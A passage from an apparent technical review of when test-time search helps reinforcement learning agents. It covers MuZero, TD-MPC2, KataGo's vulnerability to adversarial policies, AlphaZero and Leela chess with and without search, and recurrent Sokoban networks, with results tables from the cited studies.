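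MuZero's later descendants include Danihelka and colleagues' Gumbel MuZero, which learns from very small searches, and EfficientZero V2, which aims to learn from little experience. Neither appears to have comparable published scores with and without search at test time, so it is unclear whether they lose less than MuZero does when search is switched off.

### Planning in continuous control

Controlling robots and simulated bodies requires continuous actions, such as the force applied at each joint. TD-MPC2, a prominent agent for such tasks, plans by sampling 512 short sequences of actions, some of them proposed by its policy. Its model predicts the rewards from each sequence, and a value function estimates the rewards that will come after it. The planner shifts its sampling towards the best sequences and repeats the process several times. It then carries out the first action and plans again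 at the next step.

In *Think Fast, Plan Selectively*, Goh, Yang and Luan (2026) ran TD-MPC2 with and without its planner on 103 tasks from four collections. The tasks involve controlling simulated bodies and simple machines (DMControl), manipulating objects with a robot (Meta-World and ManiSkill2), and controlling realistic muscles and joints (MyoSuite). The table also includes a small network they trained to copy the planner's choices, and SAC (soft actor-critic), an agent that learns without a model. The SAC scores come from an earlier paper.

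| Collection | TD-MPC2 with planner | TD-MPC2's policy alone | Network copying the planner | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMControl (mean return) | 820 | 560 | 623 | 631 |
| Meta-World (% success) | 84 | 82 | 87 | 84 |
| MyoSuite (% success) | 40 | 18 | 35 | 38 |
| ManiSkill2 (% success) | 65 | 48 | 19 | 22 |

Switching off TD-MPC2's planner made almost no difference in Meta-World, reduced the return by about a third in DMControl and more than halved the success rate in MyoSuite. The ManiSkill2 figures are too uncertain to show much, because their 95% confidence intervals extend more than 50 points on either side, both with and without the planner. The effect varied between tasks as well as between collections, which agrees with Hamrick and colleagues' results, but the losses in DMControl and MyoSuite are much larger than MuZero's median loss.

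A likely reason is that TD-MPC2, unlike MuZero, doesn't train its policy to copy the planner's choices. Those choices enter the stored experience, but TD-MPC2 trains the policy to choose actions that the value function rates highly. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that the policy performed about as well as the planner on an easy task, making a two-legged walker run. When the body was a humanoid or a dog, the policy struggled to improve while the planner kept performing well.

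For the humanoid and the dog, the planner's chosen sequence beat the policy's proposals by a margin that kept growing during training, according to the agent's own estimates. The weak policy can also hold the planner back, because the value the planner uses at the end of each sequence estimates what would happen if that policy took over.

Wang and colleagues' agent, BMPC, trains its policy to imitate the planner and then uses the improved policy to guide later planning, as in expert iteration. They report that this produced better policies than TD-MPC2's method and also improved the planner, with the clearest gains on difficult movement tasks. Copying the planner only once, after training, seems less effective. Goh and colleagues' copying network nearly matched the planner in MyoSuite but recovered only about a quarter of the loss in DMControl. They explain that such a network's small errors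 may lead it into situations outside the planner's demonstrations, from which it can't recover.

When an agent does much worse with its planner switched off, this shows that the agent depends on its planner, but it is much weaker evidence that the task requires planning at test time. In MyoSuite, TD-MPC2's success rate fell from 40% to 18% without its planner, while SAC, which has no planner, reached 38%. The confidence intervals are wide, but a cached policy trained to act without a planner can apparently do about as well on these tasks as TD-MPC2 does with one.

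Two smaller sets of results from 2026 show that the type of planner matters and that planners depend on cached policies. *Slot-MPC* (2026), which describes an agent that represents a scene as separate objects, reports cases in which planning improved little or not at all on the policy alone. On more complex robot manipulation tasks, however, a planner that adjusted its actions by following gradients through the model did notably better than the policy. *Dream-MPC* (2026) tests a planner without the policy that normally suggests its starting action sequences. Even with 512 random starting sequences and extra rounds of improvement, this planner had a lower average score than the policy alone in all four tests. The difference was negligible in one test, but in another the planner averaged 7 and the policy 458.

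## Why does more search at test time often fail to help?

More search helps only if the extra imagined futures are accurate enough to improve the agent's choice. Hamrick and colleagues tested trained MuZero agents, which normally use 10 to 50 simulations per move, with up to 625. At 625 simulations, the agents scored a median of 4.7 percentage points lower than with their usual number. The usual search had raised scores by 7.4 points on the same tasks, so searching at least 12 times as much seems to have removed more than half of that benefit.

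The effect of more simulations differed between tasks. The table shows rank correlations between the number of simulations and the score. These are near 1 if the score consistently rises with more simulations and near −1 if it consistently falls, but they don't measure how much the score changes. An asterisk marks a correlation too weak to distinguish from zero.

| Task | Search with the learned model | Search with the true simulator |
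|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Sokoban | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Humanoid | 0.32* | 0.48 |
| Cheetah | 0.25* | 0.76 |
| Hero | −0.12* | 0.08* |
| Ms. Pacman | −0.23* | 0.97 |
| Minipacman | −0.39 | 0.46 |

With the learned model, scores in Acrobot and Sokoban improved slightly as the search budget grew, while scores in Minipacman fell. Some of the gains were small because the agent had little room to improve. In Sokoban, for example, it already solved 97% of its levels. But this can't explain why a larger search lowered the score in Minipacman.

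### Errors in the learned model

A larger search usually looks further ahead, so the model's errors can compound over more steps. MuZero trains its model on five imagined steps, but a search of several hundred simulations can go much deeper.

Hamrick and colleagues tested this explanation by letting the search use the true simulator instead of the learned model. The results improved slightly. At 25, 125 and 625 simulations, the median gain over the ordinary agent was about 2 points. The exception was Ms. Pacman, whose score more than doubled at 625 simulations. Part of that gain may come from hidden information in the simulator, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible.

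At 625 simulations, the median change was a loss of 4.7 points with the learned model and a gain of about 2 with the simulator. Model error seems to explain most of the harm from very large searches, but not why the gains stayed so small even with a perfect model. The harm is clearest in Minipacman, where the correlation changed from negative to positive. The ghosts in that game move partly at random, but MuZero's model predicts a single next state for each action, which may be one source of the error.

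Agents other than MuZero also learn inaccurate models. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested three kinds of agent on three simple control tasks. They ran each agent's model forward through a recorded series of actions and compared the hidden state it predicted with the one the agent formed from the real observations. TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3, which trains its policy on imagined experience, both earned high rewards even though their predictions became inaccurate within a few steps. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the predictions of models trained on images departed from the real motion within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds.

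Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the policy and value networks may compensate for the poor model. The third agent, LeWM, fits this suggestion. It learns its model without reward and then plans with it, so it has no trained policy or value function to fall back on, and its predictions were not good enough for it to do well. However, the recorded actions came from a random policy, so the test measured the models partly in situations that a trained agent would seldom reach, where they are probably worse.

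### Errors in the value function

When the search uses the true simulator, the remaining errors must come from the policy prior or the value function. To separate these two sources, Hamrick and colleagues replaced MCTS with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper. Their version ignored the policy prior and kept the highest value found along each branch, whereas MCTS averages values. It then chose the action with the highest value.

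Scores fell sharply with any amount of breadth-first search, whether it used the learned model or the simulator. The result is easiest to interpret in Sokoban, where the agent has five actions. With the simulator, five simulations try each action once and give the exact position that follows, so the value function only has to rank five positions. An agent that followed this ranking did substantially worse than the raw policy, which did no lookahead.

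If the policy and the value function were both accurate, they would rank the same move highest. The raw policy solves 85% of levels, so the moves it ranks highest must usually be good. The value function must therefore often give a higher value to a worse move that the policy would not choose.

Training can easily produce this mismatch. The value function learns from positions that the agent has reached, and a competent agent rarely reaches the positions that follow a terrible move. In the one-box puzzle, the policy can learn from search results to give the fatal push almost no probability. The agent then stops making the push, so it collects few new examples of the box stuck below the target. The value function may keep giving that position a high value because the box is next to the target. This does little harm to ordinary MuZero, whose prior steers the search away from the push. But breadth-first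 search examines the push every time, and chooses it if its estimated value is higher than those of the other moves.

Choosing the highest of several uncertain values also makes errors more likely to affect the choice. Suppose a position has one good move and four worse ones, and the value function has a 1% chance of overrating each worse move enough to put it first. If these errors are independent, the agent will choose a worse move 3.9% of the time. If a level had 50 such positions, the agent would have an 87% chance of making at least one such mistake, although not every mistake would be fatal.

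The experiment changed both how the search used the prior and how it combined values, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed to the collapse. Hamrick and colleagues still expect the same problem in tasks with rare rewards for any planner that relies on the value function without the policy prior. An example is random shooting, which tries out random sequences of actions.

MCTS also moves in this direction as its budget grows, because each simulation reduces the prior's weight. In Minipacman, that weight would fall from about 0.26 at 10 simulations to 0.05 at 625, according to the formula from Grill and colleagues. The agent's choice would then depend much more on the estimated returns, including those for moves it rarely makes. Hamrick and colleagues note that MCTS with a limited tree depth and unlimited simulations gives the same answer as breadth-first search.

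A more recent example comes from *AlphaDefect* (2026), which describes an agent for the card game Slay the Spire 2. Its search replaces the policy's favourite action q with another action a only if

Q(a) − Q(q) > β · log(π(q) / π(a))

where Q is the value found by the search, π is the policy's probability and β is a constant. The more strongly the policy prefers its favourite, the larger the advantage another action needs. In positions from the game's third act, raising the budget from 32 simulations to 128 or 256 changed the win rate by −0.3 and −0.2 points, with a margin of error of almost three points.

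The small search's choices were already stable. Two searches of the same position, each with its own random guesses about the hidden information, chose the same action 94% of the time. More simulations make a search's choice more stable, but if the value estimates are wrong, the search can converge on a bad move. *AlphaDefect* concludes that its value estimates probably limit the search more than the simulation budget does.

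### The prior keeps the search where the model is accurate

The policy prior can protect the search from the model's errors as well as the value function's. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 20 or 30 MuZero agents on each of three tasks: Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and the Atari game Breakout. They gave each learned model a sequence of h actions and measured its error as

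|Σ<sub>k</sub> γ<sup>k</sup>(r<sub>k</sub> − u<sub>k</sub>)|, summed over k = 0, 1, …, h − 1

where r<sub>k</sub> is the real reward at step k and u<sub>k</sub> is the predicted reward. This measure leaves out the value function, so any error comes from the model.

Predictions were accurate over short horizons but got worse over longer ones, even for the policy that had collected the model's training data. The model also made larger errors on action sequences that the agent was less likely to take. This pattern appeared in all three tasks and seemed to strengthen with more training, possibly because the agent's behaviour became less varied.

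He et al. then used models from early in training to evaluate the better policies that the same agents learned later, and found large errors in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. This limits what a search can discover, because the model may not predict the rewards of a much better policy until the agent has started to follow it. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because the test covered only five steps there and ten in the other tasks.

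To see how these errors affect planning, He and colleagues ran MCTS with and without the policy prior. Without it, the search gave every action the same prior probability. They also removed the value function and estimated each leaf's value by simulating random actions from that leaf in the model.

Without the prior, planning with the learned model worked somewhat in Cart Pole, though far less well than planning with the true model, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the prior and enough simulations, it beat the raw policy in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but the improvement was again much smaller than with the true model. In Breakout, more simulations raised the score, but never above the raw policy's.

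In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, removing the prior hurt search with the learned model more than search with the true model, and extra simulations did not quickly close the gap. If the prior helped only by pointing the search towards good moves, which saves time, removing it would matter about as much with either model, and less as the budget grew. He and colleagues also checked the imagined paths in Cart Pole. With the prior, the search stayed closer to the agent's usual actions, and the model's errors along those paths were smaller.

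Random play at the leaves makes this a harsh test, because it takes the model through long sequences of unlikely actions, where the model is least accurate. Ordinary MuZero never does this. With their normal search, which includes the value function, the same agents did substantially better than their raw policies in all three tasks. In Breakout, the value function may therefore provide much of the benefit of search. He and colleagues speculate that MuZero's model may help mainly because learning it gives the network a better basis for its policy and values, and less because it supports planning.

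### When planning corrects the model's errors

Other evidence shows that search can tolerate a good deal of model error. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues trained MuZero on nine-by-nine Go, Gomoku (in which players try to get five stones in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. They also trained a decoder, a network that turns MuZero's hidden states back into pictures of the game.

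The pictures became less accurate the further ahead the model predicted, and this happened faster in the Atari games than in the board games. The Gomoku search trees also contained impossible positions, in which a player had placed a stone on an occupied point or the game had continued after a win. These positions did less harm than one might expect, because the value estimates still matched the result for about ten steps past the end of a game.

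Guei and colleagues argue that averaging over the tree helps to correct the model's errors, much as Silver and colleagues had argued for the network's errors in AlphaZero. They tested this by comparing the network's average value estimate over successive imagined positions with its average over the corresponding real positions. In Go, the error was much smaller for averages over 15 or 30 positions than for single positions, because estimates that were too high offset others that were too low. In Pong, averaging made little difference because the errors consistently went in one direction, though they stayed within a narrow range.

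These results are compatible with those of He and colleagues. Guei and colleagues followed games that MuZero had played, so their averages didn't cover the unusual moves on which the model is worst. They also used the network's own evaluation of the real position as the standard, so their test couldn't detect errors in that evaluation. Their experiment therefore shows that averaging can reduce errors the model introduces on familiar moves, but not that it can correct a mistaken value function.

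The effect of more simulations on playing strength depended on the game. Play improved in Go and Gomoku but stayed flat in Pong, where the agent already achieved the best possible score. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, play got worse once the search reached thousands of simulations. These agents had trained with only 16 or 18 simulations per move, and the Ms. Pacman agent scored about a tenth as much as Hamrick and colleagues' agent, so a stronger agent might start to decline at a different number of simulations.

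In Go, more search often does help. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, reports that playing strength on the nine-by-nine board can rise with the number of simulations at test time.

### Search in unfamiliar mazes

Researchers often argue that planning should help agents generalize, because an agent that can work out the consequences of its actions doesn't need to have seen the same situation before. Hamrick and colleagues tested this in Minipacman by training agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes, then testing them on new mazes from the same random generator and on a hand-designed maze of a different style.

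In both kinds of new maze, the agents' scores with the learned model rose very slightly as the budget increased to 125 simulations, then dropped sharply beyond that. The model had to predict events in mazes it had never seen, so errors could build up quickly along the longer imagined paths.

The true simulator removed that difficulty, and search then helped more, especially for agents that had trained on few mazes. But the scores levelled off well below those of agents trained directly on the kind of maze used in the test, and started to fall at 3,125 simulations even though every imagined step was correct. Hamrick and colleagues attribute this decline to errors in the value function and the policy prior. Scores fell much less than with breadth-first search because the prior kept the search close to the agent's usual moves.

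Variety in training mattered more than search in Hamrick and colleagues' analysis of the simulator results, where the number of training mazes explained about three times as much of the variation in scores as the search budget did. That ratio depends on the ranges they tested, but the comparison was reasonably fair to search because the budgets went up to 3,125 simulations.

Planning with an accurate model can therefore make up for some of what an agent missed in training, but in this game it was a poor substitute for broader experience. Hamrick and colleagues point out another problem with the idea that planning produces generalization. A search that relies on the policy and value function won't work well in new situations where those fail, and where they do work, it is unclear how much the agent needs the search. One small game is too little evidence to settle the question, and a planner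 that depended less on cached values might generalize better.

### Misjudgements that survive very large searches

The strongest evidence that search can fail to correct a value error comes from Go programs. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent, called an adversary, specifically to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learns by playing itself and chooses its moves with MCTS, much as AlphaZero does. It searches with the actual rules of Go, so errors in a learned model can't explain its losses to the adversary.

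The adversary loses even to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of connected stones and then capturing the whole ring. The table shows how often the adversary won as KataGo searched with more visits, which are roughly equivalent to simulations.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
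| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. A search of 10 million visits takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The last two win rates each come from only 50 games, so the difference between them could be due to chance, but the overall decline is clear. More search helped KataGo but did not make it safe from the attack.

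In the games it lost, KataGo typically predicted a win with over 99% confidence until shortly before the end, often until one move before the capture. This suggests why extra search was so inefficient. If the value function misevaluates the ring in every position before the capture, each simulation that stops too early returns nearly the same wrong value, so the errors don't cancel. The search can correct the evaluation only when enough simulations reach the capture itself. Wang and colleagues did find that KataGo evaluated the decisive positions more accurately with more search.

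Later attempts to fix the problem only partly succeeded. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences, trained new adversaries against each, and measured how often those adversaries won when the defended program used 65,536 search visits per move.

| Defence | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Adding positions from known attacks to KataGo's training | 56% |
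| Nine rounds of training against successively updated adversaries | 42% |
| Replacing the type of neural network with a vision transformer | 78% |

The first two defences worked well against the attacks used in training, but new adversaries found variations that the programs still misjudged. Tseng and colleagues report that humans see these variations as only slightly different and find them about equally easy to defend against. The programs had apparently learned to handle particular arrangements of stones without learning the general principle.

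Search corrected some of these misjudgements much better than others. Another adversary beat the program trained over nine rounds in 81% of games when the program used 512 visits per move, but in only 4% when it used 4,096. A different adversary still won 42% of its games against the same program at 65,536 visits.

The transformer result makes it unlikely that the original type of network caused the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play training, in which a program meets only opponents that play as it does and may never explore the positions an adversary would steer it into. Hamrick and colleagues explain the breadth-first results in a similar way. In both explanations, the value function is wrong about positions that the agent's own behaviour rarely produces. The adversaries were trained to find such positions, so their win rates don't show how often KataGo misjudges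 a position in ordinary play.

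## In which tasks does search at test time still matter greatly?

Search at test time still makes a large difference in Go, chess and coordination problems with enormous numbers of possible solutions. In ordinary play at Go and chess, a network without search is hundreds or even thousands of Elo points weaker than the same network with it. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the possible points. However, the KataGo games show that search can fail to correct particular misjudgements.

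### Go

The widest gap comes from AlphaGo Zero, the program from which DeepMind developed AlphaZero. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports a rating of 5,185 when the program searched for five seconds per move, and 3,055 when it played its network's most probable move without searching. Taken literally, the 2,130-point difference means the raw policy would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Nobody could check that by playing the games, and the estimate of such a wide gap depends on results against players of intermediate strength.

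The raw policy, a single trained network playing without search, was still strong. Its rating was close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the earlier version that combined its networks with search to beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. Adding search at test time raised the rating by another 2,000 points.

MuZero also kept getting stronger at Go with longer searches. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained it with about 0.1 seconds of search per move and tested it with up to ten seconds. Even with the longer searches, it played as well as AlphaZero, which searches with the true rules. DeepMind's 2020 blog post about MuZero reported a gain of more than 1,000 Elo points as the time per move rose from 0.1 to 50 seconds. In Atari, MuZero's gains were small and levelled off at around 100 simulations.

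### Chess with and without search

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) compared several chess players in a tournament with 400 games per pair. Two of the players were AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method. Each played with its policy network alone, with its value network alone, and with a search of 400 simulations per move. The paper also used chess puzzles, which a player solves only by finding every move of the winning sequence.

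| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy only | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value only | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Transformer trained to play without search | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2,711 | 99.8% |

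Search added 693 Elo points to AlphaZero's raw policy and 566 to Leela's. With gaps that large, the raw policies would score about 2% and 4% against the same programs with search.

AlphaZero and Leela both played better with the value network alone than with the policy network alone. The value network can choose a move only by comparing the positions that the legal moves lead to, so it uses the rules to look one move ahead. Switching from the policy to the value network recovered 31% of the Elo that AlphaZero lost without search and 22% of what Leela lost. Most of the benefit of search therefore came from looking more than one move ahead. In Sokoban, by contrast, Hamrick and colleagues found that an agent that ranked moves by value alone did much worse than its raw policy.

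*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) shows how the benefit of search changes with the search budget in a smaller network. The network has 6.32 million parameters and trained for two and a half days, with 300 to 800 simulations per move. Its final version played 100-game matches against Stockfish at fixed search limits.

| Simulations per move | Elo | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
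| None (raw policy) | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The first 100 simulations provided half of the total gain of 1,593 points. Each later tenfold increase added less, but the network was still improving at more than 100 times the budget it had trained with. Hamrick and colleagues' Minipacman agents had already got worse at 625 simulations. One likely reason for the difference is that the chess search uses the exact rules instead of a learned model.

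These ratings come from a single training run and have margins of error of about 50 points. They also use a different scale from the tournament ratings, so the two tables can't be combined.

### How far a network can replace search

The transformer in the first table is the best test of how well a network can play chess without any search. Ruoss and colleagues took 10 million games between people on Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would take one copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict these estimates. To choose a move, the transformer scores each legal move separately, without generating the position that would follow, and plays the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

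The transformer reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, mostly in positions that were not in its training data. About 15% of the positions in ordinary test games had appeared in that data, mainly positions from early in the game, and only 1.3% of the puzzle positions had.

Amortization can therefore do much more than store a move for each familiar position, since the network learned a general way to estimate what Stockfish's search would find. Some of that computation might resemble lookahead inside the network, but we can't tell from playing strength. In a test of smaller networks with equal parameter counts, those with 16 layers solved 81.3% of puzzles, compared with 54.7% for those with two layers, and 32 layers brought no further gain. Deeper networks can carry out more steps in sequence, which would help with lookahead but also with many other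 computations.

The transformer was still much weaker than Stockfish, the program it had learned from. Stockfish was 412 Elo points stronger when it used the same time limit as in the training data, so the transformer would score about 9% against it. AlphaZero with 400 simulations was 171 points stronger than the transformer, although the two solved almost the same share of puzzles.

Larger networks narrowed the gap with Stockfish slowly. Versions with 9 million, 136 million and 270 million parameters were rated 2,025, 2,259 and 2,299, a gain of 40 to 60 points per doubling in size. At that rate, matching Stockfish would take another seven to ten doublings, and the gains may shrink before then. Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether scale alone would be enough.

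The transformer also had a weakness that better value estimates might not fix. In a winning position, several moves may have predicted win chances near 100%. The network scores each position afresh, so it can alternate between winning plans and sometimes draw or lose. In such positions, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves if Stockfish also rated all five as winning, so the player had some help from search in games it had almost won.

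Against other programs on Lichess, the transformer's rating was only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games that a program would play on, that programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely, and that ratings earned against people and against programs may not be comparable. They also warn against directly comparing the different kinds of program in their tournament, because these were trained differently and received different information about the game. The comparisons of AlphaZero and Leela with and without search avoid most of these problems.

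The transformer learned from labelled examples rather than by reinforcement learning, so it shows how much a network can learn from a search, but not how much a typical reinforcement learning agent actually learns.

### An agent that never trained with search

AlphaZero's raw policy might be weak only because training never required it to play without search, as seems to be true of TD-MPC2's policy. KLENT, an agent described in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is a useful test of this explanation because it trains without search.

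KLENT's network outputs a policy π and an estimated return Q for each action. During training, the agent picks its moves from an adjusted policy:

π′(a|s) ∝ exp[(Q(s, a) + β log π(a|s)) / (α + β)]

Actions with higher estimated returns become more likely. The constant β keeps the new policy close to the old one, and α keeps it from settling on a single action too early. The network then learns to output π′ directly and learns Q from the results of its games.

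KLENT, which trains without search, learned a strong raw policy in nine-by-nine Go. After 800 million simulator steps of training, it won 89% of its games against a fixed opponent, with neither side searching. AlphaZero, which spends most of its simulator steps on search, won 69% after the same number of steps with the best search budget tested, and needed about 4 billion steps to reach 89%. Search during training was important for MuZero in Hamrick and colleagues' experiments, but these results show that an agent can learn to play Go well without it.

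KLENT still played Go better when it could search at test time. The experimenters added a standard tree search to the trained network and tested it with no search and with seven budgets from 16 to 800 simulations, against an opponent that used 800 simulations per move. KLENT's win rate rose with the number of simulations, so search in Go can also help a network that trained without it.

Search didn't remove the differences between networks in Go or Hex either. When every player used 800 simulations, KLENT won 89% of its Go games against the fixed opponent, compared with 37% for Gumbel AlphaZero and 7% for AlphaZero. KLENT's two 89% results are not directly comparable, because the opponent searched in only one of them. In Hex, the three agents won 98%, 47% and 8% of their games, respectively. In Othello, each won about half.

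### Exchanging training for search

The chess and Go results suggest that an agent can reach the same strength through more training or through more search. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this exchange by training AlphaZero agents of many sizes to play Hex on boards of up to nine by nine. For a fixed playing strength, each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the compute needed at test time by a factor of about 15. If training compute grows by a factor of k, the search compute falls from s to

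s / 15<sup>log<sub>10</sub>(k)</sup> ≈ s / k<sup>1.18</sup>

Suppose an agent took 1 million units of compute to train and uses 1,000 units of search per move. With 10 million units of training, it could play equally well with about 67 units per move. The extra training uses 9 million units and saves about 933 per move, so it reduces total compute only after about 9,600 moves. More training is therefore more efficient for an agent that will play millions of games, while more search is more efficient for one that will play only a few.

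The exchange stops when the search has shrunk to a single evaluation of the current position, because the agent is then using its raw policy and has no search left to cut. The exchange rate comes from one fairly small game and may differ elsewhere.

Jones's result indicates that search can be essential for a network with little training but nearly useless for a larger one that has trained much longer on the same game. The 10% median loss in Hamrick and colleagues' experiments and the 2,130-point loss in AlphaGo Zero therefore depend on the networks tested as well as the tasks.

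### Searching over complete solutions

In many practical problems, an agent can try out complete solutions in a simulator before committing to one. *Breaking the Performance Ceiling in Reinforcement Learning requires Inference Strategies* (Chalumeau, Rajaonarivonivelomanantsoa and colleagues, 2025) studies 17 difficult tasks of this kind, in which several agents must cooperate. The agents move packages around a warehouse without colliding, fight battles in the video game StarCraft, or connect points on a circuit board without crossing wires. The number of possible solutions grows exponentially with problem size.

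Chalumeau and colleagues trained each policy until it stopped improving. In 14 of the 17 tasks, the best policy still scored below 70% on a scale adjusted for each task. They then allowed 30 seconds of search per problem, with 64 attempts running in parallel, and kept the best solution. The best search method improved on the best single attempt by 45% on average (median 36%, range 9.5% to 126%), and the gains were generally largest in the hardest tasks.

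The simplest method samples actions from the policy many times. If one attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 64 succeeds is

1 − 0.95<sup>64</sup> ≈ 96%

A policy that almost always fails on its first try can become very reliable if it gets enough attempts, even without learning anything new. This works only if the agent can recognize a successful attempt and repeat it. Chalumeau and colleagues assume a simulator that can score each attempt. That assumption is realistic for planning deliveries or circuit layouts, but not for a robot that gets one try in an uncertain environment.

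COMPASS, the best method overall, trains one network to behave in many different ways, depending on an extra set of input numbers. At test time, it searches for the numbers that work best on the current problem, rather than only repeating attempts. Because COMPASS needs an additional phase of training, the 45% gain doesn't come entirely from computation at test time.

These methods count as search, but most don't look ahead before each move as MCTS does. Their success shows that a fully trained policy can miss much better solutions, but it is little evidence of how often an agent should stop to plan during a single attempt. Chalumeau and colleagues also tested sampling alone on Craftax, a single-agent survival game, and found a 37% gain from 30 seconds of search.

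### Search in an unfamiliar layout

In a small experiment, Tan and Motani (2022) tested whether search can correct a policy's mistakes when the board changes but the rules stay the same. They used *Brick Tic-Tac-Toe*, in which two players try to get four in a row on a seven-by-seven board with one blocked square. The first player can always win with perfect play, wherever the blocked square is.

Tan and Motani trained AlphaZero with the blocked square in the centre, then tested it with that square moved one space diagonally. The opponent was a conventional program that looked two moves ahead and scored positions with a hand-written formula. Playing first with the familiar layout, AlphaZero won all 100 games, even without search. With the new layout, it lost all 100, whether it used no search, 100 simulations or 1,000 simulations.

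A tree search with no neural network did better than AlphaZero in the new layout. It estimated the value of positions by playing random moves to the end of the game. It won 9 of 100 games with 1,000 simulations and 51 with 10,000. Its results were the same in both layouts because it hadn't been trained on either. In the new layout, AlphaZero's cached policy and values were apparently worse than having no cached knowledge.

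One new layout is a narrow test, so Tan and Motani also tried all 49 positions of the blocked square, with ten games for each. They repeated this with agents that had trained on two or three layouts. The table shows the share of games AlphaZero won.

| Layouts in training | 100 simulations | 1,000 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| One | 28.4% | 74.3% |
| Two | 62.4% | 84.7% |
| Three | 90.4% | 98.6% |

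Search helped much more here than the first test suggested. Ten times as many simulations raised the win rate of the agent trained on one layout by 46 percentage points, but training on two more layouts raised it by 62 points without extra search. Variety in training also mattered more than search in Hamrick and colleagues' mazes, although search made up for a lack of variety better in this game.

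### Which features predict a large gain?

Search at test time seems to be more valuable when the model is accurate, the network is small for its task, the task has many distinct positions, and the outcome depends on one exact sequence of moves. The evidence is strongest for the first two conditions.

Some experiments tested directly how much a model's accuracy matters by replacing the learned model with the true one. This helped planning a great deal in He and colleagues' control tasks but usually added little to the score in Hamrick and colleagues' tasks. An accurate model therefore allows a large gain but doesn't guarantee one.

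Jones varied both the network's training compute and the amount of search, and found that better-trained agents needed less search to reach the same strength. The chess results fit this pattern, since search added less to Leela than to AlphaZero, whose raw policy was weaker. But the two programs differ in too many other ways for this comparison to count as a separate test.

The importance of many distinct positions is mostly inferred from comparing board games with Atari. A network is more likely to meet familiar situations in an Atari game, but Atari also differs from Go in its rewards, its learned models and how close agents are to the maximum score. The tic-tac-toe results come closer to testing the effect directly. The benefit of extra search fell from 46 points to 22 and then to 8 as the agents trained on more layouts. However, the agents with more training also had less room to improve.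 Extra search removed 64%, 59% and then 85% of their losses, so its proportional benefit did not steadily decline.

The claim about exact sequences is also an inference. It is plausible because a policy that is usually right at each move can still fail when every move has to be right. In the chess puzzles, search reduced AlphaZero's failure rate from 43.9% to 4.4%. But the transformer solved 95.4% of the same puzzles without search, so a cached policy can be enough even when a task requires an exact sequence. A direct test would use the same network to compare the benefit of search in positions with one winning move and in equally unfamiliar positions with several.

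These features don't explain every large gain from search. Acrobot has no opponent and its model was hard to learn, yet removing search hurt MuZero's performance more there than in any other task Hamrick and colleagues tested. MuZero's raw policy may have been too imprecise to keep the pendulum balanced.

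## Does a Sokoban network without a planner benefit from extra thinking time?

A recurrent Sokoban network with no built-in planner solves about five percentage points more medium-difficulty levels when it gets a few extra time steps before its first move, even though it receives no new information during those steps. Guez and colleagues reported this in 2019, and two later groups found the same with their own networks.

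### The network and its training

The DRC network keeps an internal state laid out like the Sokoban board, with a block of numbers for each square. DRC(3,3) makes three passes through its layers at each time step. On each pass, a layer updates a square's numbers using the picture, the output of the layer before it, and its own earlier numbers for that square and the eight around it. The last layer's output feeds into the first layer on the next pass. The state also carries over to the next time step, so the network can continue an unfinished computation after the agent moves. A final part of the network turns the state into a policy and a value estimate.

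Each update to a square uses detailed information only from nearby squares, so information about a wall on one side of the board needs several updates to reach a box on the other. The network also gives every square a summary of the whole board, but that summary loses most of the detail about where things are. This delay in spreading detailed information may be one reason extra updates help with long routes.

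Guez and colleagues trained the network without a model or a search. After each action, training adjusts the weights in the direction

(g<sub>t</sub> − v(h<sub>t</sub>)) · ∇ log π(a<sub>t</sub> | h<sub>t</sub>)

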